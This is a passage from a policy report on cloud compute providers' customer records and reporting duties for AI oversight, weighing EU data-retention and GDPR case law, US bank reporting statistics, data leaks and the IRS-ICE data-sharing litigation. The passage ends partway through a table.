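Governments have passed the suitability test easily. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), researchers at the European Parliament, note in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* that the Court's rulings have not so far referred to quantitative evidence. In a 2020 study for the European Commission, police forces could not supply reliable figures on how often retained records had decided a case. An academic study published in 2026, however, found that crime fell in 11 countries at least a year after they introduced retention, apparently because people felt watched rather than because police caught more offenders. But the feeling of being watched is also the main harm that privacy advocates complain about, which weakens the finding as an argument for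 retention. The finding would also apply poorly to foreign hackers who rent servers under false names.

Sweden and the United Kingdom kept their national retention laws after the 2014 judgment. Tele2 Sverige, a telecom company, stopped storing the data, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to resume. In Britain, the member of parliament Tom Watson and others challenged a law under which companies could be ordered to keep data for up to a year. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court held that states may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, but may require targeted retention limited by objective criteria, for example to particular people or places. Authorities normally need independent review before they access the data, and they must tell the people affected once doing so no longer endangers the investigation.

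Governments then asked whether a stronger aim could justify more. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep data for about a year. The Court set up a scale that matches the sensitivity of the data to the importance of the aim:

| Aim | What a state may make all providers keep |
|---|---|
| National security, under a genuine threat that is present or foreseeable | Traffic and location data, for a limited and reviewable period |
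| Serious crime | IP addresses of the source of a connection, for a strictly limited period |
| Any crime | Civil identity, such as names and addresses |

In the same judgment, the ruling closest to cloud computing concerns a French law that required hosting companies to store data about their users. These companies fall under the GDPR rather than the telecom privacy directive, but the Court applied equivalent limits through Article 23 of the GDPR and again rejected general retention. A government therefore could not avoid these limits by arguing that compute providers are not telecom companies.

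Sending data to the state is harder to justify than storing it. In *Privacy International*, decided the same day, the Court considered British orders that made telecom companies pass bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies. It held that general and indiscriminate transmission went beyond what was strictly necessary, even for national security. The lawyer Wery, in *Terrorisme et vie privée sont-ils inconciliables ?* (2020), described the rulings as barring both general transmission and general retention. Of the three reporting arrangements, the periodic report naming every customer is therefore the most open to challenge.

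Germany tried much shorter periods, requiring four weeks of storage for location data and ten weeks for most other traffic data, and leaving out email. Two internet providers, SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland, challenged the law in court. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court held that it still went too far, because even a few weeks of such data can reveal someone's habits, movements and social contacts. A short retention limit reduces the harm from a scheme that covers everyone, but may not make the scheme lawful.

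### Passenger records and registers of owners

In two other 2022 cases, the data were closer to a customer file than to a phone record. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian rights group challenged the Belgian law that implemented an EU directive on airline passenger records. The directive requires airlines to send booking details for flights into and out of the EU to national police units, which compare them with databases and risk criteria. The units could keep the data for five years, masking names after six months.

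The Court let the directive stand but read it narrowly. States may use the records only against terrorism and against serious crime with an objective link to air travel. After six months, they may keep only the records of passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk. The police may not use self-learning systems to set the risk criteria, and a person must check each match. So the Court accepts the routine transfer of data about people who are not under suspicion, at least at a border and for narrow purposes.

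The Court also narrowed a catch-all field in the directive's list of booking data. It limited "general remarks" to the details about unaccompanied minors that the list specified, because an open-ended field would not be clear and precise. The American draft's request for "any other information available" on accounts whose holders a provider could not verify has the same defect, and a European court would probably narrow or remove it.

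The other case concerned a 2018 EU rule that opened national registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public to fight money laundering. A company and a business owner in Luxembourg asked the register to restrict access to their details, and it refused. The Court ruled in November 2022 that the public-access rule was invalid. The registers showed each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake, so anyone could learn about the owner's wealth and investments. The Commission argued that it was difficult to define who had a legitimate interest in the data, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to give everyone access.

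Authorities and banks kept their access. Under the ruling, a cloud reporting scheme could still collect owners' names, but with strict limits on who sees them. The ruling would also weigh against a design that gave owners' personal details to chip sellers or other companies that don't need them for their tasks.

### Can separate storage make wider retention lawful?

*La Quadrature du Net II* (2024) relaxed the rule on IP addresses. A French agency sent warnings to people who shared films and music illegally. Copyright groups collected the IP addresses, and internet providers matched them to names. The Court allowed this system even though such infringement is not serious crime and the earlier scale therefore seemed to rule it out. As a condition, providers must keep IP addresses, identities and other data strictly separate, so that nobody can combine them to profile a person. The Court also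 required independent review before the agency linked a name to repeated infringements in a way that might reveal private matters.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, now wants to extend this reasoning to all traffic and location data. He gave an opinion on September 3, 2026 about a Belgian law that lets telecom companies keep data to combat fraud and network attacks. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he considers that separated storage could make general retention lawful under strict conditions. The Belgian law fails his test because it requires no real separation and lets companies decide what data they need and how long to extend storage. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

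Digital-rights campaigners oppose the change. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) object that the Court has always treated storage as an intrusion, whether or not anyone later looks at the data. They are right about the case law. Szpunar also has a practical point, which they report: the current scale forces companies to keep overlapping sets of data for different purposes, and each extra copy is another target for thieves. The national security exception has not worked well either. Berthélémy and Lund observe that France and Denmark have in effect made it permanent.

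Watertight separation would conflict with part of the purpose of a compute provider's KYC file. An investigator may need to match a login address to a name, which the 2024 judgment permits under conditions. But linking two suspicious accounts through payment details, login times and hardware choices requires combining the categories of data that separation is meant to keep apart.

### The start-up's file

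The Brazilian start-up rents from a provider in the United States, so the GDPR would not normally apply. Suppose instead that it rents its 1,000 chips from the provider's Irish subsidiary, and that Ireland passes a reporting law. The GDPR would then protect the start-up's Brazilian engineers as fully as Irish ones, because Article 3 covers any company that handles personal data through an establishment in the EU. On a reasonable reading of the cases, EU law would treat the file as follows.

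| Record | Whose personal data? | Storage for all customers | Automatic report to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of contacts and owners | Staff and owners | Probably lawful with a ceiling | Probably lawful for a narrowly defined event |
| Login addresses and times | Staff | Lawful for a limited period, under conditions | Hard to justify without suspicion |
| Chip count, hours and dates | Usually nobody's | Few limits in the GDPR | Few limits in the GDPR |
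| Detailed network traffic | Possibly the start-up's own users | Hard to justify by law | Very probably unlawful |

Rules requiring identity data have the strongest legal support. Besides the 2020 scale, they are supported by *Breyer v. Germany*, a 2020 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg. Germany required telecom companies to record the name, address and birth date of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. The court found no violation, partly because the data were limited and companies had to delete them by the end of the calendar year after the contract ended. The German requirement is much like a KYC check with a limit on retention. Payment card numbers and ownership stakes reveal more than a name and address, so a legislature would need separate reasons for including them.

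The login records are more difficult. An Irish law could probably require storage for a limited period to investigate serious cyberattacks. That period should run from each login, since the American draft's retention rule keeps the oldest entries longest, regardless of their usefulness. It would be hard to defend sending a ministry all 1,440 of the engineers' login entries because the start-up crossed a computing threshold, since the ministry could learn about the training run without knowing where the engineers were.

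Most workload metadata about the start-up are outside the GDPR because they describe a company's machines. They become personal data if the record includes the username of the engineer who launched the job, but a provider can easily remove the username from a report. If the customer is a sole trader, even the chip count is personal data.

Network records need more care than the other machine readings. If the start-up uses its chips to run a chatbot, a detailed log of connections may contain the IP addresses of everyone who talks to it. These people have no account with the provider and no reason to expect that a record of them exists. An authority could learn roughly as much about the size of the job from the total data sent each hour, which would not identify the chatbot's users.

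### How far do telephone and travel records resemble cloud records?

The Court's rulings in the telephone cases depended on how many people the records covered and how much they revealed about private life. Nearly everyone uses a phone, and a few months of records can reveal someone's doctor, religion and friends. Large compute customers are few and mostly companies, and a list of rented chips reveals little about anyone's private life. A duty limited to large customers would also more easily meet the Court's demand for an objective criterion.

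Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers with three account users each, and another 40 customers that each rent at least 1,000 chips and have 30 account users.

- People covered if the duty applies to everyone: 100,000 × 3 + 40 × 30 = 301,200
- People covered above 1,000 chips: 40 × 30 = 1,200, or about 0.4 percent

The comparison with telephone records is much more apt for the small accounts that matter in hacking investigations. Students, journalists and people running private email servers hold such accounts, and their login records are much like the data in the telecom cases. A scheme that collects identity and access data on all these customers needs the full set of safeguards. The argument that cloud customers are mostly companies applies to reporting on training runs and for chip controls, but not to reporting for tracing attackers.

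Airline records are a closer match for event reports, because in both cases a company sends the state data about people nobody suspects. The Court tolerated this partly because air travel has an objective link to the crimes in question and passengers cross a border. Renting many chips is linked to AI risk but less closely to any crime, so a reporting law would do better to rely on a regulatory aim and ask for company data. The security threat may be more concentrated among compute customers than among air passengers, since one customer with thousands of chips can matter more than a million passengers. That strengthens the case for monitoring large customers, but not for naming their staff.

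The cases are least useful for protecting commercial secrets. None of the tests above would stop a ministry from collecting the start-up's chip count every month and giving it to an official who advises a rival.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers this gap. It requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Under its second paragraph, authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" to assess the risk of an AI system and exercise their powers. They must secure the data and delete them as soon as they no longer need them for the original purpose.

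This is useful to copy because it applies to company data as well as personal data, and because it binds the authority, whereas the American draft's retention rules bind only the provider. The Act also permits confidential exchanges with regulators outside the EU only under confidentiality arrangements that guarantee adequate protection.

A cloud reporting rule modeled on Article 78 of the AI Act would need substantial additions. Article 78 limits what authorities request, but an automatic report arrives without a request, so the rule would need to limit the fields in the reporting form. Article 78 also lets the authority decide what is strictly necessary, with no prior independent review. It requires deletion as soon as the authority no longer needs the data, which could mean two months or ten years, so the rule would need a fixed retention period or at least a fixed review date. The European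 Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a news release on the simplification measures that Parliament approved in June, describes them as maintaining the law's main provisions.

The Act also shows that a government can learn about training runs without involving the cloud provider. Developers of general-purpose models must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes is met above 10^25 training operations. The start-up's run, at 2 × 10^24 operations, is a fifth of that. The provider discloses nothing, and the customer knows what the government has received. But a developer who wants to hide a model can stay silent, and the Commission would have no cloud report to check against.

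### When an American order reaches European customers

Suppose a Munich company also rents from the Irish subsidiary, and a United States agency orders the American parent to disclose the customer's file. Microsoft faced a similar conflict in 2013, when American investigators obtained a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft fought the warrant up to the Supreme Court, and the case ended in 2018 after Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to produce data they control even if they store it abroad.

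Article 48 of the GDPR allows European authorities and courts to recognize or enforce a foreign order for personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The EU and the United States have such a treaty, which lets prosecutors ask European authorities for help with criminal investigations. It was not designed for routine reports to an export-control agency.

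Article 48 leaves open other grounds for transferring data, but they fit a reporting duty badly. An American regulation is not a legal obligation under Article 6(3), because it comes from neither the EU nor a member state. Article 49 permits transfers for important public interests only if EU or national law recognizes them. Its last resort, a company's compelling legitimate interests, requires that the transfer not be repetitive and that it concern only a limited number of people. A provider might defend handing over one suspected attacker's records on such grounds, but hardly a standing duty to report every large training run within 15 days. It risks a European fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover if it complies with the American order, and American penalties if it refuses.

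The conflict may be narrower in practice. The American draft would not have covered the Munich customer unless the Irish subsidiary was reselling its parent's capacity. Some European account data is already in the United States, because a 2023 EU decision allowed certified American companies to receive it, with an exception for disclosures that American law requires. Much of the information officials need for export control is also company data. They can receive the location of a parent's headquarters and the number of chips without a breach of the GDPR, which gives American officials a reason to leave engineers' names out of their forms.

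EU law also gives company data some protection. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires reasons and proportionality, the order is specific, and a court can review the provider's objection. Even then, the provider must disclose only the minimum amount of data. A targeted order could meet these conditions, but a blanket reporting duty might fail simply because it is not specific.

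### The planned data-retention law

The EU has had no common retention law since the 2014 judgment. The Commission has been preparing a new one for telecom and internet services. TechRadar (2025) reported in *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* that national governments wanted the law to include cloud storage. If the final text defines cloud services broadly, compute providers could face a European retention duty that was not designed for AI.

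The Commission planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps publish a proposal by the end of June. Ireland held the Council's rotating presidency in July, and its justice minister was still waiting for both that month, according to *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention, Children's Rights*, a statement carried by Cork Safety Alerts. The Commission appears not to have published a proposal by early December. Mildebrath and González Vidal attribute part of the uncertainty to reservations from at least one influential member state.

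Most governments that answered a Council survey favored storing data for around a year, and for no less than six months. They doubted that targeted retention would work and preferred to vary storage periods and the types of data stored, with strict rules on access. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, replied that limits on access cannot make up for a lack of limits on storage. The Court has so far taken the same view, and it would almost certainly have to rule on any law built on the governments' model.

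Campaigners and some academics prefer a "quick freeze", in which an authority orders a provider to preserve existing records about a particular customer. This approach is attractive for compute providers because billing already requires them to keep most of the useful facts for a time. It fails if the provider never verified the customer's identity, or if it deleted the login records before anyone noticed an attack.

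Since August 18, 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to directly order a provider in another to preserve or produce electronic evidence. The Irish Times (2026) noted in *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* that technology companies hold a large amount of data in Ireland. European Digital Rights, a campaign group, argues that the power to issue these orders makes a new retention law unnecessary. The Commission's expert group answers that an order is useless if the provider has nothing left to preserve.

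### Changes to the GDPR

The EU is also revising the GDPR, but the existing text applies for now. National governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026. They would keep the definition of personal data but clarify when pseudonymized data, meaning data with names replaced by codes, still identify someone (The Brussels Times, 2026, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, and the privacy group noyb (2026) examined more than 1,000 amendments there in its *Ranking* of members.

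The rules on pseudonymized data could matter a great deal for cloud reports. In *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, Tar (2026) described a September draft under which pseudonymized data would not be personal data for an organization that cannot identify the individual. A provider could then send a ministry records labeled "customer 4471, user 3" and keep the key, and the ministry might argue that the GDPR did not apply to its copy.

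That argument would be weak if the ministry could legally obtain the key. In *Breyer*, an earlier case from 2016, the Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing IP address could be personal data for a German government website, because the government had legal means to identify the visitor with the internet provider's help. An agency that can demand a customer's name from the cloud provider is in much the same position. A reporting law would probably have to deny the agency that power to keep the agency's copy of the data outside the GDPR, and the agency would then need another body to identify a customer when it found something suspicious.

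## What has happened to comparable records held by governments and companies?

American banks have reported on their customers to the government since the early 1970s. Tax investigators search the reports in nearly all their cases, but law enforcement never opens most of the reports, and some have leaked. Cloud reporting borrows from this system, and the draft cloud rule took the name Customer Identification Program from the rules for banks.

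### Two kinds of bank report

Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. A bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. The report includes the name, address and taxpayer number of the person at the counter and of anyone they are acting for.

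A suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on the bank's judgment. Banks generally file one for transactions of $5,000 or more that look like money laundering, tax evasion or another crime, and explain in writing what seemed wrong. They are not allowed to tell the customer.

The cloud draft's report on training runs is closer to a CTR, because a provider would have to file it even if it didn't suspect the customer of anything. Customers would also be tempted to split up their computing to avoid the report, as bank customers split their cash into smaller amounts to avoid a CTR. Splitting cash this way is a crime called structuring, and banks flag more than 900,000 instances of it a year. A bank can add up deposits across its own branches, but a cloud provider can't see the chips that a customer rents from other providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate against evasion. They also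 ask the government to explain what information competing providers could share without breaking antitrust law.

### How many reports do investigators open?

Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The best evidence on what happens to these reports after filing concerns CTRs and comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

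GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) covers the 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal during that time. In 2023, they opened less than 3 percent through the portal and their internal systems combined.

These percentages are rough. An agent can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, and the portal counts them all as opened. An agent can also read a report's main fields on the results page without opening it, and this isn't recorded. But neither problem seems large enough to change the conclusion that most CTRs go unread.

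Agencies open few additional currency transaction reports (CTRs) after the first three years. They had opened 5.7 percent within three years of filing and 6.6 percent within five. For 2014 reports, the only ones old enough to check at nine years, the figure was 7.6 percent. Banks must keep their own copies for five years, while FinCEN's policy until June 2024 was to keep CTRs accessible indefinitely.

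There is no equally good count for SARs. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote in June that 4 percent of SARs lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. That figure appears to come from a study of about 640,000 SARs from 2017 by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. It is old, and it misses some uses of SARs, since an investigator can learn a suspect's address from a report without contacting the bank.

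Over-reporting on this scale is a real danger for the cloud draft's identity files, but a much smaller one for its reports on training runs. If providers filed 200 training-run reports a year, an analyst who spent an hour on each could read them all in five weeks. The analyst would have far too many to read, like the CTR readers, if Commerce set the threshold so low that 200,000 runs crossed it.

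### What the reports are worth to investigators

The strongest evidence in favor of bank reports comes from IRS Criminal Investigation, the tax agency's police arm. Its agents searched FinCEN's data in 94 percent of their cases in 2025. In 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, a bank report named the main suspect. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports that year. Reports were linked to 47.6 percent of active investigations in its organized crime and drug program, but only 15.1 percent in international terrorism. FinCEN does not explain how much the reports contributed to those arrests.

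In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, an estimated 91 percent called CTRs important to their investigations or prosecutions. In FinCEN's own user survey, 90 percent of about 1,400 respondents said the data helped to identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

Opponents look at how many cases a report actually started. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates the number at around 275 a year for IRS Criminal Investigation. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, misreads one of FinCEN's percentages, however. He takes 11.7 percent to be the share of investigations that began with a SAR, when it is the share that began with any bank report. Using his own estimate of 2,631 investigations, the figures come out like this:

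- Investigations that began with any bank report: 2,631 × 0.117 ≈ 308
- Of these, investigations that began with a SAR: 308 × 0.893 ≈ 275
- Of these, investigations that began with a CTR: 308 × 0.092 ≈ 28

So his headline figure covers only SARs, and the correct total is slightly higher. But banks filed roughly 770,000 CTRs for every investigation that a CTR started at the agency. This comparison is unfair to CTRs because it covers only one of the 464 agencies that can search the reports, but hardly any of the others publish comparable figures. Only an estimated 13 percent of agencies track their use of CTRs. GAO also found weaknesses in the Justice Department's first annual statistics on bank reports, which left out two agencies that tracked some uses.

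Anthony's better argument is that if reports mostly help after investigators already have a suspect, there is no reason to collect them in advance, because investigators could get a warrant for the bank's records. GAO's survey partly supports him. An estimated 91 percent of agencies could have used bank records instead of CTRs, but 40 percent said this would have been less efficient. Tax investigators added that a CTR may name the person who carried the cash, which a bank's ordinary records may not.

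Agencies can also query records that banks hold. Under the 314(a) program, an agency with credible evidence against someone sends the name through FinCEN to financial institutions, which search their own files. Agencies made 1,065 such requests in 2025, naming 6,883 people, and got 64,259 positive responses. The institutions kept their files on everyone else. Only about a quarter of agencies thought these requests would have served them as efficiently as CTRs, so the added privacy slows agencies down. The delay should be smaller for compute providers because they have few very large customers.

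Even a program like this can expand. Coin Center's *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans’ bank accounts* describes a congressional letter alleging that FinCEN and the FBI may have bypassed 314(a) by circulating broad search criteria and encouraging banks to report matching customers in suspicious activity reports. This remains an allegation, but the cloud draft would have created a similar risk by rewarding providers for voluntarily cooperating with law enforcement.

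Officials also see some value in reports that nobody reads. Criminals know about the $10,000 rule, and their efforts to stay below it often get them noticed. A computing threshold might work the same way, since splitting a big training run between providers is slow and awkward. But it would also affect honest customers. Banks told GAO that some people break up a large transaction only because they are uncomfortable giving personal details, and the bank then has to report them as suspicious.

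### The cost of reporting and a threshold from 1972

FinCEN estimates that a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes 1.98 hours. Based on that figure, the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) puts the annual cost of all SARs at $326.8 million. A Bank Policy Institute survey of banks found an average of 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report*. At the hourly wage FinCEN uses, that would bring the total to about $3.5 billion.

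The two estimates cover different work. FinCEN counts writing, reviewing and filing the report. The software that monitors transactions and the staff who sort through its alerts are the expensive parts, but FinCEN has said it lacked the information to include them. A cloud provider would probably also spend more on finding a training run among thousands of jobs than on filling in a form about it.

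Identity checks are expensive too. A GAO review of 11 banks, summarized in regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), attributed 29 percent of compliance costs to identity checks and 28 percent to reporting. CTRs cost less than SARs, though estimates again vary widely. FinCEN's figures imply about $3.40 per CTR, while some banks gave GAO figures between $10 and $81.

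Much of the volume comes from the Treasury's failure to raise the $10,000 threshold it set in 1972, which was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer currency transaction reports (CTRs) in every year since 2014. Doubling it would have cut CTRs by 65 percent. GAO reported that doubling the threshold for suspicious activity reports (SARs) would have cut SARs by only 21 percent, presumably because they depend on more than the amount of a transaction.

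Law enforcement agencies mostly oppose raising the threshold, and they have a point. Reports of smaller amounts are the easiest to cut because there are so many of them, but they include many of the useful ones. The IRS puts the median cash amounts on CTRs used in its criminal investigations between $12,000 and $12,543, so a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated more than half of those reports.

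Computing thresholds become outdated faster. Egan and Heim note that the computing used to train leading models grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023, and they want the government to reassess any threshold regularly. Without regular reassessment, a threshold that covered three companies in its first year could cover hundreds a few years later, and the officials reading the reports would have little reason to object.

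The government has recently tried to collect less from banks. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to let them concentrate on higher-risk customers. In November it withdrew a six-year-old plan to extend the collection of identifying information to much smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. These steps came after half a century of filings, which is a good reason to put a review date in a cloud rule from the beginning.

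### Leaks and intrusions

Records of this kind have escaped from governments and companies, through insiders as well as hackers.

| Disclosed | Holder | Size | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | FinCEN | More than 2,100 SARs | Bank customers, transactions and the banks' suspicions |
| December 2024 | Treasury Department | More than 400 computers and 3,000 files | Unclassified documents, some on sanctions and investigations |
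| February 2025 | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | About 150,000 emails | Sensitive information on banks' finances |
| May 2025 | Coinbase | 69,461 customers | Identity documents, contact details, balances and transactions |
| October 2025 | Discord's support contractor | About 70,000 users | Photos of identity documents |

The first leak became known as the FinCEN Files. BuzzFeed News obtained the reports and shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, whose partners in more than 100 newsrooms used them to show that banks could report payments as suspicious and keep processing them. The reporting had clear public value, but it also exposed people whom banks had only suspected of wrongdoing.

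Natalie Mayflower Edwards, a senior FinCEN adviser, pleaded guilty in January 2020 to conspiring to disclose suspicious activity reports (SARs) to a journalist. She was entitled to see the reports for her work, so encryption and strong passwords would not have stopped her. Limiting the number of people with access does more to prevent this kind of leak. The Treasury has been more careful with its newer database of company owners, which it opened to only six law enforcement agencies, and GAO was monitoring the arrangements.

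The leaked suspicious activity reports (SARs) were less than 0.02 percent of those filed between 2011 and 2017, yet they caused an international scandal. A register of large training runs would hold far fewer reports. A year's worth might fit in one email attachment, so one careless or dishonest employee could release them all.

Attackers got into Treasury staff computers using a key they had stolen from BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote technical support. The Treasury blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. Bloomberg reported the numbers in the table in January 2025 and said that the intruders had concentrated on offices dealing with sanctions and international affairs. Public accounts do not mention the database of bank reports among the systems they reached. The case is still a concern for export control, because an agency that collected the names of Chinese-owned cloud customers would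 hold information the same attackers would want, including which front companies it had noticed and which it had missed.

The emails in the third row may be the nearest equivalent to compute records, because they concerned companies rather than individuals. Starting in 2023, intruders read the email of some officials at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. After the scale of the breach became public in April 2025, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon began sending the agency less data electronically. A cloud provider that lost confidence in the Commerce Department might do the same, or give the shortest answers the rule allowed.

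Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, must check its customers' identities under much the same laws as banks. Criminals bribed some of its support staff abroad to copy customer records, then demanded $20 million, which the company refused to pay. Discord, a messaging service, asked some users for identity documents when they disputed a decision about their age, and photos of those documents leaked through a contractor that handled support requests.

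In both cases the weak point was customer support, where staff need to see documents to handle exceptions. The cloud draft would have produced many exceptions, such as foreign customers whose documents did not match. Keeping only a description of each document, as the draft allowed, would have limited the damage from a theft, because a thief can't use a description to open an account elsewhere.

These incidents show that a rule can't assume the data will stay with the recipients it names. They aren't enough to estimate how often such records leak, because nobody counts the databases that stay secure.

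### Tax records and immigration enforcement

A government can also change how it uses its records. American tax law generally forbids the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to pass on what taxpayers tell it. Congress tightened this rule in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to use tax files against political opponents. One of the exceptions in Section 6103 of the tax code lets other federal agencies obtain limited information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax.

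On April 7, 2025, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement based on that exception. The agreement let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) send the IRS the names and addresses of immigrants under criminal investigation, including for staying in the country after a final removal order. The IRS would supply their current addresses. In June 2025, ICE requested the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS found matches for about 47,000 and sent ICE their addresses in August.

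The government argued that Congress had written the exception for this kind of request and that the agreement stayed within it. At first the courts accepted this argument. In May 2025 a federal judge in Washington declined to block the agreement in a suit by immigrant groups, and an appeals panel upheld that decision in February 2026.

A second suit, by taxpayer advocates and others, challenged how the IRS handled the requests, and in November 2025 another federal judge blocked the sharing. The law requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, which helps the IRS confirm it has the right person. The judge later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times and had turned over addresses even where ICE had entered random numbers as the ZIP code, according to a Courthouse News item posted by lamplighter (2026) under the title *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing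 Plan with ICE Unlawful*.

On September 8, 2026, the appeals court upheld the injunction against the IRS sharing taxpayer data with immigration authorities (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The three judges were unanimous (Bramwell 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). They held that the challengers had the right to sue and that the arrangement probably violates the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). Because the injunction is preliminary, the ruling is not a final judgment.

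Legal limits on what data can be used for still have some value. Section 6103 gave the challengers something to enforce, and it worked in the end. But the IRS had shared the addresses in August 2025, three months before the first order blocking the sharing, and a court can't undo the disclosure of where someone lives. The limit also depended on somebody reading the requests, and a system that accepts random digits as an address checks only that the field is filled in.

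Compute records would have weaker legal protection than tax records, because the cloud draft appears to contain nothing like section 6103 to restrict what Commerce does with reports on training runs. But the start-up, unlike an immigrant taxpayer, has lawyers and a choice of suppliers, and any new use of its reports is more likely to involve trade policy than deportation. An immigrant whose address reaches ICE may get a visit, but the start-up might never learn that its plans had reached a rival, even if it noticed that the rival was well prepared.

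### The argument from decentralized AI

Some critics of AI oversight worry more about the lawful holder of the records than about leaks. Supporters of decentralized AI, in which many independent parties share computing and control, distrust any arrangement that puts one institution in charge. Emad Mostaque left Stability AI, the image-generation company he founded, in March 2024 to work on decentralized AI, writing that the world was "not going to beat centralized AI with more centralized AI". Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai and a defender of open models, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways".

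Neither was discussing cloud customer records, but the argument extends easily to them, though that version does not seem to have one well-known author. Someone who knows what each company is training, and on how many chips, can use the information to favor one competitor, pressure another or copy a third. An official who knew that the Brazilian start-up had 1,000 chips for only 60 days could delay a decision the company needed until the rental ran out. A cloud company with its own AI models could see which customers were growing fastest and start building the same product.

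The fear of copying has the best support. The European Commission investigated Amazon over its use of confidential sales data from independent sellers on its marketplace, who compete with Amazon's own retail business. In December 2022 Amazon made binding promises to stop using the data for that business, without a finding that it had broken the law. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that partnerships with AI developers had given large cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not get. Some of that access came from the cloud companies' investments in the developers, so an ordinary compute rental may reveal less.

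Supporters of compute oversight say openly that it would give governments leverage. Egan and Heim count it as a benefit that oversight would help the United States promote or enforce AI standards abroad. They cite Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection, who wanted to reserve the newest American chips for buyers that accept minimum standards. How reassuring that is depends on who sets the standards. There seems to be no documented case of officials using compute records to favor a company, but the American reporting scheme never took effect, so this is weak evidence that they would not.

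Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, by Synergy Research Group's count, and all three develop AI models that compete with their customers' products. They know what their customers rent whether or not any government asks, so abolishing government reporting would not protect a start-up from its own provider. The provider can raise the start-up's prices or refuse to serve it, but a government can do more with the same knowledge, because it can fine the start-up, investigate it or deny it a license.

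The other reply is that a lack of oversight also leaves power unchecked. If nobody outside the largest AI companies can tell what they are training, the public has to rely on what those companies choose to announce. Egan and Heim argue that compute records would let the government check whether developers keep their voluntary safety promises. This is a good argument for some outside check on the largest developers, but it only weakly supports a register of everyone else.

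A register limited to rented chips would record start-ups but miss richer rivals that own their data centers. That is roughly the favoritism critics fear, even if nobody intended it. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep the same records on their internal chip use. This would be fairer to small companies, but it would also make the register more valuable to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

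Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a prominent supporter of decentralization, has proposed a control that would not need a register. His 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later* suggests building large-scale AI hardware so that it runs only with weekly signatures from several international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the signatories could slow down the whole industry in an emergency but could not favor or single out one company. The design would not help an investigator who needs to know who rented a particular server on a given day.

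## Which facts about customers and workloads does an authority need?

An authority needs only a few facts about most customers. The facts it needs depend on whether it is enforcing sanctions and export controls, investigating a cyberattack, or watching for very large training runs. None of these purposes requires providers to routinely hand over customer content.

### What can a provider observe?

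In 2024 Heim and colleagues sorted the available information into five categories. They considered whether providers already collected each one and whether a customer could falsify it.

| Category | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, IP addresses, login times | Yes | Yes, much of it |
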